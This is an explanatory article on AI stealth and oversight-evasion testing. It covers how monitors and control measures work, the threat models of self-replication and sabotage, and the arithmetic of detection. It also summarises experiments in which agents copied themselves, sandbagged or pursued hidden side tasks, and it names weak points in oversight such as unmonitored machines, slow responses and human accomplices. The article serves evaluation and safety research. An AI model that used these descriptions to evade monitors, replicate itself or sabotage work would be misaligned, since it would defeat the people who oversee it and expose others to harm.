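# Stealth and Oversight-Evasion Tests of AI Models, and Why Dangerous Autonomy Is Thought to Depend on Them

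## What stealth, oversight and situational awareness mean in AI safety tests

Stealth tests measure whether an AI model can pursue an objective without being noticed by the people and programs that oversee it. Companies that build large language models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the non-profit evaluator METR run such tests, often alongside tests of situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use facts about itself and its deployment, including how people monitor it. Evaluators want to learn, before a model is widely used, whether it could do serious harm on its own. People could probably stop some of the harms that worry evaluators most, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers, if they noticed early enough.

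### Agents and their overseers

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, known as scaffolding, that passes its text to tools such as a command line, a browser or a mailbox, returns the results to it, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, examined GPT-4 for OpenAI, the scaffolding was little more than a loop. It let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of self-replication, tests the agent together with its tools, because the tools allow a model to act on a plan. Most writers still say "the model" when they mean the model, scaffolding and tools together. This does little harm if readers remember that the same model may be able to do much more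 with better tools.

Oversight is all the ways people can notice and stop what a model does. Much of it predates AI. Software companies, for example, have colleagues review each other's code before it enters the product, keep logs of who did what, and run security software that raises an alert when a computer behaves oddly. Default oversight means extending these ordinary checks on human employees to AI agents.

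The newer part of oversight is the automated monitor, usually another language model, which reads the record of an agent's work and flags anything that looks wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that read the agent's actions (the commands it issues and what they return), its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and it is useful to an overseer because it may reveal a plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors limited to actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, notes that reading the chain of thought still misses some misbehaviour,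 as do all other known oversight methods. Monitorability is the degree to which monitors can catch a model when it does something undesirable, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties it depends on are weakening.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's October 2026 system for overseeing its agents. Classifiers that need little compute first screen patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs any suspicious-looking episode so that human responders can step in where necessary. Because the classifiers may miss things, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of what they clear to the reviewing model. Internal coding work and the largest training runs skip the classifiers and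 go directly to the reviewing model.

Oversight still relies on people, who have limited attention. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point out that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, so an alert may go unread. Human review can also be less independent than it looks, because an agent that submits code usually submits its own explanation too. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which summarises an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, notes that reviewers tend to go along with that explanation.

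Detecting a model's unwanted action helps only if it happens in time. In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet, which OpenAI had not intended. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Help Net Security had reported in June that Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed the work of their internal coding agents only after a session had ended, in OpenAI's case about 30 minutes later, so a warning could arrive after colleagues had merged the code into the shared product. By October OpenAI was running these checks at the end of each turn of an agent's work, according to NDTV Profit. How quickly a problem must be caught depends on the harm.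 A copy of a model on a stranger's computer is much harder to recall than a bad line of code, which engineers can remove the next morning if nothing important has run on it overnight.

### Names for what the tests look for

Stealth is the ability to pursue an objective undetected by the oversight in place. An agent that gets past a hurried reviewer who sees only the finished product may be caught immediately by a monitor that reads its reasoning, so a stealth score means little without a description of who or what was overseeing the agent.

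Situational awareness is broader and mostly harmless. It includes knowing which model the agent runs on, which tools it has, and whether anyone stores its logs. An assistant that can tell it has no internet access wastes less of its user's time. The same ability matters for stealth because an agent can more easily avoid a check if it can find out that the check exists. Evaluators infer "awareness" from what the model writes and does, and the term does not imply consciousness. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, troubles evaluators most directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly identify certain tasks as tests and then behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

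Self-proliferation, or autonomous replication, means that a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps itself running there. The best-known version of the idea is "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* as the capacity to acquire resources, make copies, and cope with new difficulties. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a related term, "rogue deployment", for a set of agents that run autonomously "without human knowledge or permission", which could happen on the developer's own machines.

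Sabotage is when a model covertly damages the code, research or decisions it was asked to help with. Some sources define it differently. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses the word only for direct interference with the mechanisms of control, such as disabling a monitor. This narrower definition excludes quietly spoiling an experiment, which is the standard case under the wider one.

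Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on work at the evaluation group Apollo Research, Meinke gives three requirements for it. The model must have a goal and pursue it coherently. It must be situationally aware enough to recognize that the developer did not intend this goal and would obstruct the model if it pursued the goal openly. And it must conclude that it should undermine the developer's control. A scheming model may act at once while avoiding detection, which Meinke calls covert subversion, or it may behave impeccably for now but for the wrong reasons, which he calls deferred subversion. Sandbagging, deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test, is an example of deferred subversion.

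Stealth is an ability, whereas scheming is a way of behaving. A model could be very good at going unnoticed but use that skill only when asked, and another could scheme so clumsily that the first reviewer caught it.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

That contrast is an example of the broader distinction between capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when told to try, and propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. A capability test openly instructs the model to attempt the behaviour, so success is not evidence of bad intent. A propensity test omits the instruction and records what the model does.

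The circumstances of deployment also matter, and METR accounts for them with a distinction borrowed from detective work between means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* uses a similar division. It scores misaligned motives, operational capability and weakened control separately, then multiplies the scores, which reflects the idea that all three must coincide. A low score for any one lowers the result: scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.081, whereas their average would be 0.63. Stealth is hard to fit into a scheme that treats the three as separate, however, because an agent that becomes better at avoiding notice both gains a capability and weakens the control over it.

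The result of a capability test depends partly on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to bring out the model's best performance. They write better prompts, supply suitable tools, let the model try repeatedly, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). If elicitation is weak, a failure may reflect the evaluators' limits more than the model's. For example, ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released, so the *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls ARC's findings preliminary and says that a reliable judgement would need both. A low score can also result from sandbagging, in which a model that has the skill holds back on purpose.

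Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. For some coding questions, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the rate at which the model solved a problem at least once in 100 attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 2% chance per attempt becomes about 87% over 100 attempts. The calculation is different for covert action, because an attempt can end in discovery. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed unseen, 10% lead to discovery, and the rest fail without consequence. The chance of success before discovery is then at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or one in six, however many times the agent tries.

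### The anatomy of a stealth test

In an invented example, an AI assistant compiles an office's weekly stationery order from staff requests. This is the main task, and everyone knows about it. The testers also give the assistant a side task, which is a hidden objective. It must get a pack of green pens that nobody requested onto the order, and the testers tell it to avoid prompting objections. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, knows only about the main task. The reviewer examines the finished order and either approves it or objects.

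Suppose the testers run this a hundred times and get the following results.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
| Green pens on the order | 20 | 50 |
| No green pens on the order | 24 | 6 |

The stealth score is 20%, counting only the runs in which the assistant got the pens onto the order and the reviewer let the order pass. The assistant managed the side task itself in 70 runs, so it struggled mainly to go unnoticed. If it had managed the side task in only 20 runs and the reviewer had missed every one, the score would have been the same, but the assistant's main difficulty would have been the side task. A careful evaluator therefore looks at the whole table, and also checks whether the assistant refused in some of the runs without pens, since a refusal is weak evidence about ability.

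The reviewer also needs testing, because one who objects to every order would bring the stealth score to zero but be useless in an office. The testers therefore include ordinary runs, with no side task, and count the false alarms. They can also vary what the reviewer sees: the order alone, the order with a log of the assistant's steps, or the log with the assistant's chain of thought. A stealth score of 20% when the reviewer sees only the order might fall to almost nothing when the reviewer also sees the log and chain of thought.

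The test also requires situational awareness if the testers no longer tell the assistant how the review works. The assistant must then find out, perhaps from a page of office rules among its files, that the reviewer sees only the final order. Testers can measure situational awareness separately by asking the assistant what the reviewer can see, in a test that doesn't involve green pens.

### How the tests developed

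Tests of this kind have been concerned with covert behaviour from the start. In early 2023 OpenAI gave ARC access to versions of GPT-4 to assess whether the model could replicate autonomously and acquire resources, and the tasks listed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* include hiding traces on a server. Barnes wrote that ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude focused on the ability to gain resources autonomously and evade humans. In July 2023 ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, described the threat of autonomous replication and adaptation and set out 12 tasks to test for it. Anthropic adopted a variant that put more emphasis on exploiting software weaknesses and deceiving people, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). During 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o for the actions a model would need to copy itself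 out of its developer's control. Google DeepMind tested its models for self-proliferation and for self-reasoning, which is the ability to reason about their own set-up and change it when that helps with a task. By October 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for writers of technical standards, had separate headings for deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation.

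Before 2025, stealth was mostly one item among many in tests of autonomy. That year researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, began building test suites specifically to measure whether models could avoid notice. In 2026 assessments widened from single models to the places where they work. Between February and March, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used and monitored agents internally, to judge whether those agents could start a rogue deployment. Taylor and colleagues report that AISI also began tracking the properties that make an agent possible to monitor in its tests of unreleased models.

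## Why self-proliferation and sabotage are thought to require stealth

Many stealth tests rest on the reasoning that an agent can do grave harm only if it can go unnoticed, because people who notice in time can stop it. This reasoning appeals to developers because, if a model lacks the stealth that the harm requires, they can release it without first settling the harder question of whether it would ever want to do harm. Safety researchers call an argument based on a missing ability an inability argument. This one is only as strong as the claim that the harm requires stealth. That claim must be stated separately for self-proliferation and for sabotage, because people who notice the attempt can stop it at different points.

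### The argument for self-proliferation

METR named one version of the threat "rogue replication" in a 2024 post, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits that post with treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for self-proliferation that produces a self-sustaining population running without authorisation. For a model that starts on its developer's machines, the argument that self-proliferation requires stealth has five premises.

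1. The model must obtain its own weights, the very large file of learned numbers that makes it the model it is, and copy them out of the developer's keeping. Being noticed here ends the attempt, because the developer can cut off the transfer and still holds the only copy.
2. It must obtain computers to run on, and money to pay for them unless it steals them. Being noticed ends this attempt too, since a provider can close an account and an owner can clean an infected machine, but an agent that already holds its weights may try elsewhere.
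3. It must install itself and keep running, which means paying bills, repairing faults and replacing machines that it loses. Being noticed costs it the machine in question, and any others that an investigator can trace from there.
4. It must survive deliberate attempts to shut it down. By this point people have noticed, and the outcome depends on how far the copies have spread.
5. Until it has spread that far, the agent leaves traces of what it does, and the people who would see them have both the wish and the power to stop it.

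The agent must therefore go unnoticed from the theft of the weights until its copies are too numerous or too scattered to remove. The argument depends on the last premise, because the others show only that self-proliferation is difficult. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the same assumption when it describes real-world self-replication as several actions completed in sequence "while remaining undetected".

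A self-replicating agent would probably have to hide for a long time. One stray copy on a rented computer is a nuisance, but Kinniment and colleagues worried about thousands or millions of copies, running perhaps for years, that could pay for more copies, train more capable successors, or carry out blackmail and fraud in bulk. To reach that scale, an agent would have to keep buying or stealing machines well after its first success. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's traffic and shutting down servers both stop working once an AI system can replicate reliably. Even if that is right, the system would first have to get through a period in which one alert engineer could stop it.

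Developers can partly control how noticeable the first step, theft of the weights, would be. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an account of METR's study of four AI companies, two people must approve access to the weights at Anthropic and at OpenAI. Stealing them there would require persuading a second person as well as staying out of the logs.

### The argument for sabotage

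Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which draws on threat modelling by Phuong and colleagues, describes three ways a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) might do severe harm. In code sabotage, the model plants a flaw in software that people will run. In research sabotage, it tampers with an experiment or its analysis so that researchers reach a false conclusion, such as that the next model is safe when it isn't. In decision sabotage, it gives slanted advice to someone making a decision. The same premises apply to all three.

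1. People give the agent work whose outcome matters.
2. The agent damages the code, the research or the decision.
3. The damage gets past whatever checks the work undergoes before anyone relies on it. Being noticed here ends the attempt, because the reviewer rejects the code, repeats the experiment or asks for a second opinion.
4. People rely on the damaged work. They run the code, build on the finding or carry out the decision.
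5. The harm becomes severe before anyone traces it to its source. Being noticed at this stage cannot undo what has already happened, but it stops the harm from growing, and it may cost the agent its position if people go back over everything else it has done.

Sabotage depends on stealth more than self-proliferation does, because engineers who know about a planted flaw can fix it like any other bug.

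People can notice the damage from sabotage without recognizing the intent. Competent, well-meaning agents also make mistakes, so an engineer who finds a flaw will usually fix it without suspecting sabotage. AISI had a similar problem when it tried to detect sandbagging. Its automated monitors sometimes could not distinguish deliberate underperformance from honest error, and models make more honest errors on harder tasks. A model might therefore stay in use even after people find and fix several flaws it planted, which makes small acts of sabotage low-risk. This protects the model less when it attempts severe harm, because a long run of mistakes that serve its aims in important places begins to look like a pattern to anyone tracking them.

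Google DeepMind concludes that to cause severe harm through self-proliferation or sabotage, a model would need basic situational awareness and would have to match the best humans at stealth. The stealth requirement comes from a comparison with employees. Default oversight usually prevents substantial sabotage by staff, so a model facing the same checks would have to be better than nearly all people at evading them.

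Sabotage by employees may, however, be rare mainly because few employees want to commit it, and those who do fear losing their jobs or going to prison. If so, its rarity is little evidence of how well code review would catch a determined saboteur without those fears. An AI agent may also produce far more work than a person, which leaves reviewers less time per line. Default oversight could then stop a good but not exceptional saboteur less often than the human record suggests, in which case severe harm would still require some stealth, but less than the best humans have.

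### The arithmetic of going unnoticed

How stealthy an agent must be depends on how many actions its attempt takes. If the attempt takes *n* actions and people notice each one independently with probability *p*, the agent escapes notice on any one action with probability 1 − *p*, and on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Actions in the attempt | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
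| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |

A model can be fairly good at escaping notice on each action and still be nearly certain to fail over a long campaign. A campaign of 300 actions is plausible. In a phishing exercise that Kinniment and colleagues ran in 2023, an agent built on GPT-4 took more than a hundred, some of them spent researching the wrong person. If each action has a 1% chance of being noticed, the agent has about a 5% chance of completing 300 actions unnoticed. If the chance per action is 0.1%, that rises to about 74%. For a 90% chance of success, the chance of notice per action must be no more than about 1 in 2,850.

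Replication makes detection more likely if discovering one copy leads investigators to the others, because any copy's actions can then expose them all. Ten copies that each take 300 actions at *p* = 0.1% have about a 5% chance of all going undetected, about the same as a single copy that takes 300 actions at *p* = 1%.

David Rein, a METR researcher, reached a similar judgement after spending three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a misaligned model might escape the company's oversight. According to 80,000 Hours, he did not expect the monitoring to have a high chance of catching any particular rogue action. But he thought that an agent would need many actions to achieve much, and that people would catch it within days, or weeks at most. This is one expert's estimate, and nobody has measured *p* directly, but Rein had seen the system at work.

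The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every action and that detecting one action doesn't change the chance of detecting another. Neither is true in practice, mainly because gaps in oversight come in blocks. If a company forgets to monitor one group of machines, it misses everything an agent does there. Suppose an agent is equally likely to land where nobody looks (*p* = 0) or where *p* = 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of 300 unnoticed actions is now ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98^300, or about 50%, ten times what the simple formula gives. More generally, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is a convex function of *p*, uncertainty about *p* can only raise the average chance of escaping detection above the figure for the average *p*. An overseer who calculates the risk from an average detection rate has probably overestimated how safe the system is.

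Other dependences favour the overseer. One odd login may not merit a second look, but three odd logins and an unexplained bill do, so detection becomes more likely as traces accumulate. A suspicious investigator can also read old logs and may find dozens of actions that went unnoticed at the time. In Rein's estimate, a rogue agent might manage some small preparatory steps before it is discovered, but the company would then find and reverse most of them. Actions also differ in how visible they are. Copying a file the size of a large model's weights can be riskier than hundreds of small commands combined, in which case the outcome depends mostly on that one step.

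### The race between harm and response

Detection prevents harm only if it leaves people enough time to stop the agent. Let *H* be the time from the agent's first suspicious act until the harm is irreversible, and *R* the time people need to stop the agent after noticing it. To cause the harm, the agent has to stay hidden for *H* − *R* after that first act. If *R* is longer than *H*, it does not need to hide at all.

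This changes the calculation, because only the actions taken before *H* − *R* have to go unnoticed. Suppose the 300 actions are spread evenly over 30 days. If the overseers can shut the agent down within an hour of noticing it, nearly all 300 have to go unnoticed, and at *p* = 1% the chance of success stays at about 5%. If the shutdown takes ten days because no one is sure who has the authority to order it, only the first 200 do, and the chance rises to 13%.

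### What the replication experiments tested

Researchers have tested the other parts of self-proliferation (acquiring computers and money, installation, and persistence) much more thoroughly than stealth. In most of the experiments, nobody was trying to catch the agent.

Human overseers watched the earliest tests, the 48 runs that Kinniment and colleagues carried out in 2023, but their job was to keep the tests safe and moving. They intercepted phishing emails before these could reach anyone, and when a model refused a step, they rewrote the refusal so that the model would continue. The agents had no reason to hide from them. The agents also completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks.

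RepliBench, which AISI introduced in 2025, divides self-replication into 20 evaluations. These cover obtaining weights and computers, copying the model onto those computers, and staying there. One task is passing the identity checks that financial services run on new customers. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. AISI found that models did best at getting money and computers, and struggled to install themselves on a machine and keep their access.

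These scores come from simplified tasks in controlled settings. The tasks include obstacles such as identity checks, but no defender who follows the agent from one step to the next. Air and colleagues point out that RepliBench scores its steps separately and never as one continuous run, yet failure rates compound across steps: a model that managed each of four stages 60% of the time would get through all four only about 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. They also cite a result for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. Outside the laboratory, an agent might be caught on its first try. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate itself or that it would try to. AISI had seen no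 spontaneous attempts at self-replication.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the steps of self-replication together in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told agents built on two openly available models to replicate themselves on the machine they were running on. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a working, separate copy in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in nine of ten. The experiment had no defender, and some of the agents' behaviour was conspicuous. One agent killed the process that ran its own model while trying to resolve a suspected conflict between programs. Others rebooted the machine when they got stuck, which would probably be noticed on a server that someone was looking after.

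The group's larger study of March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, required each agent to install itself in a separate virtual machine, and 11 of 32 systems managed this at least once in ten trials. The researchers supplied the credentials the agents needed to get in. The only thing resembling a defender was a time limit of 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones. The researchers likened this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that the AI is escaping, but they set it mainly by how long the files take to copy. The limit tests speed rather than stealth, since an agent that openly reported every step would have scored just as well.

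Another test design did not instruct agents to replicate. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), agents had to keep a service running under heavy load, and copying themselves was one way to cope. The researchers described evasion of detection as the more worrying behaviour, but they scored agents on how often they completed the copying sequence. A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added an automated process that periodically scales services down to reclaim resources. Agents therefore had something to survive, but surviving this process is different from evading a person who is looking for misbehaviour.

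Air and colleagues made the task harder in another way in their 2026 experiments, where an agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, gain control of the server behind it, and leave a working model there. The best open model copied itself successfully in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude agents installed a copy of an open Qwen model instead of their own, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. In a separate demonstration, one open model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction and with no human help.

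Nobody was watching for the agent in this experiment either. Each target had a single, simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion-detection software, and the instructions specified which machine to attack. Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck in the real world would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. They say that a self-copying agent acting on its own initiative would face "additional barriers" compared with one that people release deliberately. It would first have to steal or recreate its weights, and the most capable models may need specialised equipment that is hard to get.

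The experiments make it unwise to expect models to fail at the mechanics of copying, so more of the protection must come from what the experiments left out. METR's findings from the spring of 2026 are consistent with this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that in early 2026, agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have kept one hidden, however. 80,000 Hours explains that transcripts, billing records and network logs would all have to be consistent with one another. The agents that METR studied gave justifications that did not hold up, or drew a monitor's attention by going back to check on their own sabotage.

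### Four objections

An agent might not need stealth if it can replicate faster than companies detect intrusions. Air and colleagues found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They compared this with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which the security firm Mandiant puts at ten days. In that time, an agent could make 240 to 480 copies one after another, and many more if the copies also replicated, until suitable computers ran out.

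Mandiant's figure measures how long people take to notice real intruders, who generally have every reason to hide, so it cannot show that an agent could succeed without hiding. If an agent seized expensive servers, the people using them might notice the same day. Fast harm also tends to need slow preparation, such as stealing the weights, finding targets, or gaining the necessary permissions. The objection does hold for an agent that can already do something irreversible in one step, such as deleting records that have no backup or sending money that nobody can recall. Such an agent needs no stealth, and withholding that power is safer than monitoring its use.

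The next difficulty is that some agents run unmonitored. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has switched off, but which continue to consume resources and act in its name. An agent that nobody monitors evades oversight whatever it does. The claim that harm requires stealth is then technically true but not reassuring, because even a model with no skill at hiding its actions would go unnoticed. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it lacks stealth also assumes that the organisation running it monitors what it does.

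Outsiders also provide some oversight. A cloud provider sees how much computing power an account uses, a bank sees payments, and the owner of a hacked server may notice that it has slowed down. This helps against self-proliferation, which has to take place partly on systems that outsiders own, but it does little against sabotage, because the damaged work may never leave the company.

Open models and human accomplices present a more serious problem. When a company publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them, and no developer is watching what the copies do. To allow for this, Kinniment and colleagues set a threshold for autonomous replication that does not require the ability to steal weights or escape from a developer, so it still applies if the weights leak or are stolen. AISI notes that people can strip the safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply. A willing human can also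 do the tasks that are difficult for the model. In Pan and colleagues' shutdown experiment, the agent copied itself before it was shut down because a person playing a bad actor had added code that warned it and told it to replicate.

The copies must still run on somebody's computers, so the usual reply is that the owners, the hosting companies and the police replace the developer as overseers. That reply is fair for an agent that breaks into servers but rather weak for one with a human partner. Air and colleagues estimate that the smaller models in their tests run on hardware that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. A customer who pays that bill and passes the identity check looks like any other customer, and the hosting company has no particular reason to inspect what they are running. The agent needs hardly any stealth of its own, because a person makes it look legitimate. The danger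 in this case is limited by what an open model can do and how many people are willing to help it, and a developer's test of its own closed model doesn't measure either.

Finally, people might notice a population of rogue agents and be unable to remove it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that no party could enforce a shutdown across open networks, because none has authority over all of them. Air and colleagues similarly write that there would be "no single off switch". Both descriptions, though, start with a population that already exists. A closed model would have to grow to that size from a single developer's machines, and being noticed before then would still end the attempt.

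Even when the authorities know that a population of agents exists, they may not know which computers it occupies, and each copy survives only as long as nobody traces it to a particular machine. The agents therefore still need stealth, though hiding a copy's location is a different skill from fooling a code reviewer, and a lapse now loses one copy instead of ending the whole attempt, as it would have earlier. The objection that stealth is unnecessary holds only for a copy whose location is known but which nobody will switch off, perhaps because its host profits from it or because the government of the country it sits in declines to act.

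### When stealth is a prerequisite

An AI agent needs stealth to do severe harm if three conditions hold: it depends on something its overseers control, such as its weights, its computers, its permissions or their trust; someone would see the traces it leaves; and that person can withdraw what it depends on before the harm is complete. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may do severe harm openly. Otherwise, it needs more stealth the more actions the harm takes and the faster people respond.

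Sabotage inside a company that checks its agents' work requires stealth almost by definition, because it works only while people trust the result. The company could lose the protection of those checks by letting agents approve each other's changes, or by acting on their findings faster than anyone can check them. A closed model that tried to copy itself out of its developer's systems would also need stealth until its copies were running where the developer could not reach them. After that, the need would weaken with every copy. An open model run by someone who wants it to spread does not need stealth even at the start, because its weights are public, its computers may be legitimately rented, and the person best placed to notice what it is doing wants it to succeed.

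## Tests that give a model a hidden side task

Evaluators test whether a model could sabotage its work unnoticed by giving it a hidden side task alongside its main one, as in the stationery example. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a suite of such tests in 2025, and the company has since run it on several Gemini models.

### How the challenges work

The suite has five stealth challenges. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of how AI companies test their models, lists them as cover your tracks, decision sabotage, strategic rule breaking, oversight pattern and classifier evasion. It classes them as tests of capability, not propensity. In classifier evasion, for example, the model was instructed to achieve a secret goal "at all costs", so the test doesn't measure whether it would pursue such a goal without being told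 to. The instructions also warned that a third suspicious output would end the run. In one run that Google DeepMind describes, Gemini 3 Pro had already produced two suspicious outputs and considered finishing only its main tasks. It carried on with the secret goal because the instructions had called it important.

In the "Cover your tracks" challenge, the model acts as a user's personal assistant, with a hidden task of making the user miss an important meeting. The model knows that a log records its actions and that the user may read it. The side task takes four steps, the last of which is to remove the evidence. The challenge tests whether an agent considers the traces it leaves as well as its goal.

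The strategic rule breaking task tests how well an agent judges risk. The model acts as a customer support agent that must resolve as many tickets as it can while following rules about how to handle each type. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system makes spot checks and penalises violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest agent earns 1 point in the time a rule-breaker earns 2, and that spot checks catch one violation in ten. Breaking the rules then earns 1.5 points on average if the penalty is 5 points, which is better than honest work, but only 0.5 if the penalty is 15. An agent that misjudges the odds can score badly by always cheating or by never cheating.

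The overseer differs between challenges. It may be a user who might look at a log, a program that makes spot checks, or a classifier that reads outputs. In decision sabotage, it is a person the model tries to nudge into a wrong hiring decision.

The challenges also produce different kinds of raw score, such as steps completed or tickets resolved, so Google DeepMind normalises them, or rescales them to fit on one chart. The usual formula is (model − floor) / (benchmark − floor), where the floor is the score of an agent that achieves nothing and the benchmark is a reference score, such as a human's. With a floor of 20, a benchmark of 60 and a model score of 30, the normalised score is 0.25. If the benchmark should have been 50, the same performance gives 0.33, so an error in measuring human performance changes the normalised score of every model compared with it.

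Phuong and colleagues set their benchmark by having people attempt the same challenges. A model passes if it does better than the top half of these participants, which could mean beating the median participant or, more strictly, the average of the better half. The human results also help show whether a challenge is feasible, and therefore whether failing it reflects a model's limits. In "cover your tracks", people always completed the first three steps and often remembered the fourth, so the task was clearly possible. The models of early 2025 completed the first step and sometimes one other, but almost never the remaining two.

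A failure is informative only if the testers gave the model a fair chance. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used scaffolding that made the agent summarize its recent observations and check its strategy before each action, and let it retry malformed commands up to five times. Staff also read samples of the transcripts, with help from Gemini, to look for failures caused by broken tools or faults in the test environment. These precautions make it less likely that the set-up caused a low score, although the model could still have done better with different prompts or further training.

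### The scores so far

| Models tested | Date | Stealth challenges passed |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable of several companies' models | May 2025 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No count given; "similarly to Gemini 3 Pro" |

The models that Phuong and colleagues tested in May 2025 included Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best of them showed some ability to sway the hiring decision and could handle simple, one-step side tasks. They struggled when a side task required planning several steps ahead.

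Six months later, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts and reported that it had passed one of the four challenges. It scored about the same as the Gemini 2.5 models on most of the challenges but much lower on the oversight pattern challenge. On these scores alone, the newer model appears less stealthy than its predecessors.

However, the two counts are not directly comparable, mainly because the second covers one fewer challenge. Google DeepMind's report gives the number of stealth challenges as five in one place and four in another, and the four it discusses by name do not include decision sabotage. Decision sabotage is probably the missing challenge, and it is one of those on which the earlier models did best. If they passed it, leaving it out would lower the count from two passes out of five to one out of four without any change in the models' abilities.

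The May figure covers the best performers from several companies, while the November figure covers a single model, tested in an earlier version than the one Google released. Google DeepMind expected the two versions to perform similarly because its general tests had found no material change in capability between them.

Chance also affects the scores, though it probably doesn't explain the fall on the oversight pattern challenge. If a model's true success rate on a challenge is 50%, it will usually score between 36% and 64% in 50 attempts, so a model close to the pass mark could pass one week and fail the next. A much lower score than the previous generation's is harder to explain by chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse at hiding. The model may have misread the task or approached it differently.

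Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on reasoning, the model showed stealth similar to Gemini 3 Pro's and better situational awareness. It doesn't give a stealth score. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary. The complaint is fair here because, with four challenges, a single extra pass would double the count, and "similarly" could cover a model that had moved from well below the pass mark to just below it.

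No stealth scores are known for later Gemini models, including the newest, Gemini 4 Argon. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still showed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The most recent known count is therefore nearly a year old and comes from a model that Google has since replaced.

### Is the pass mark a safety margin?

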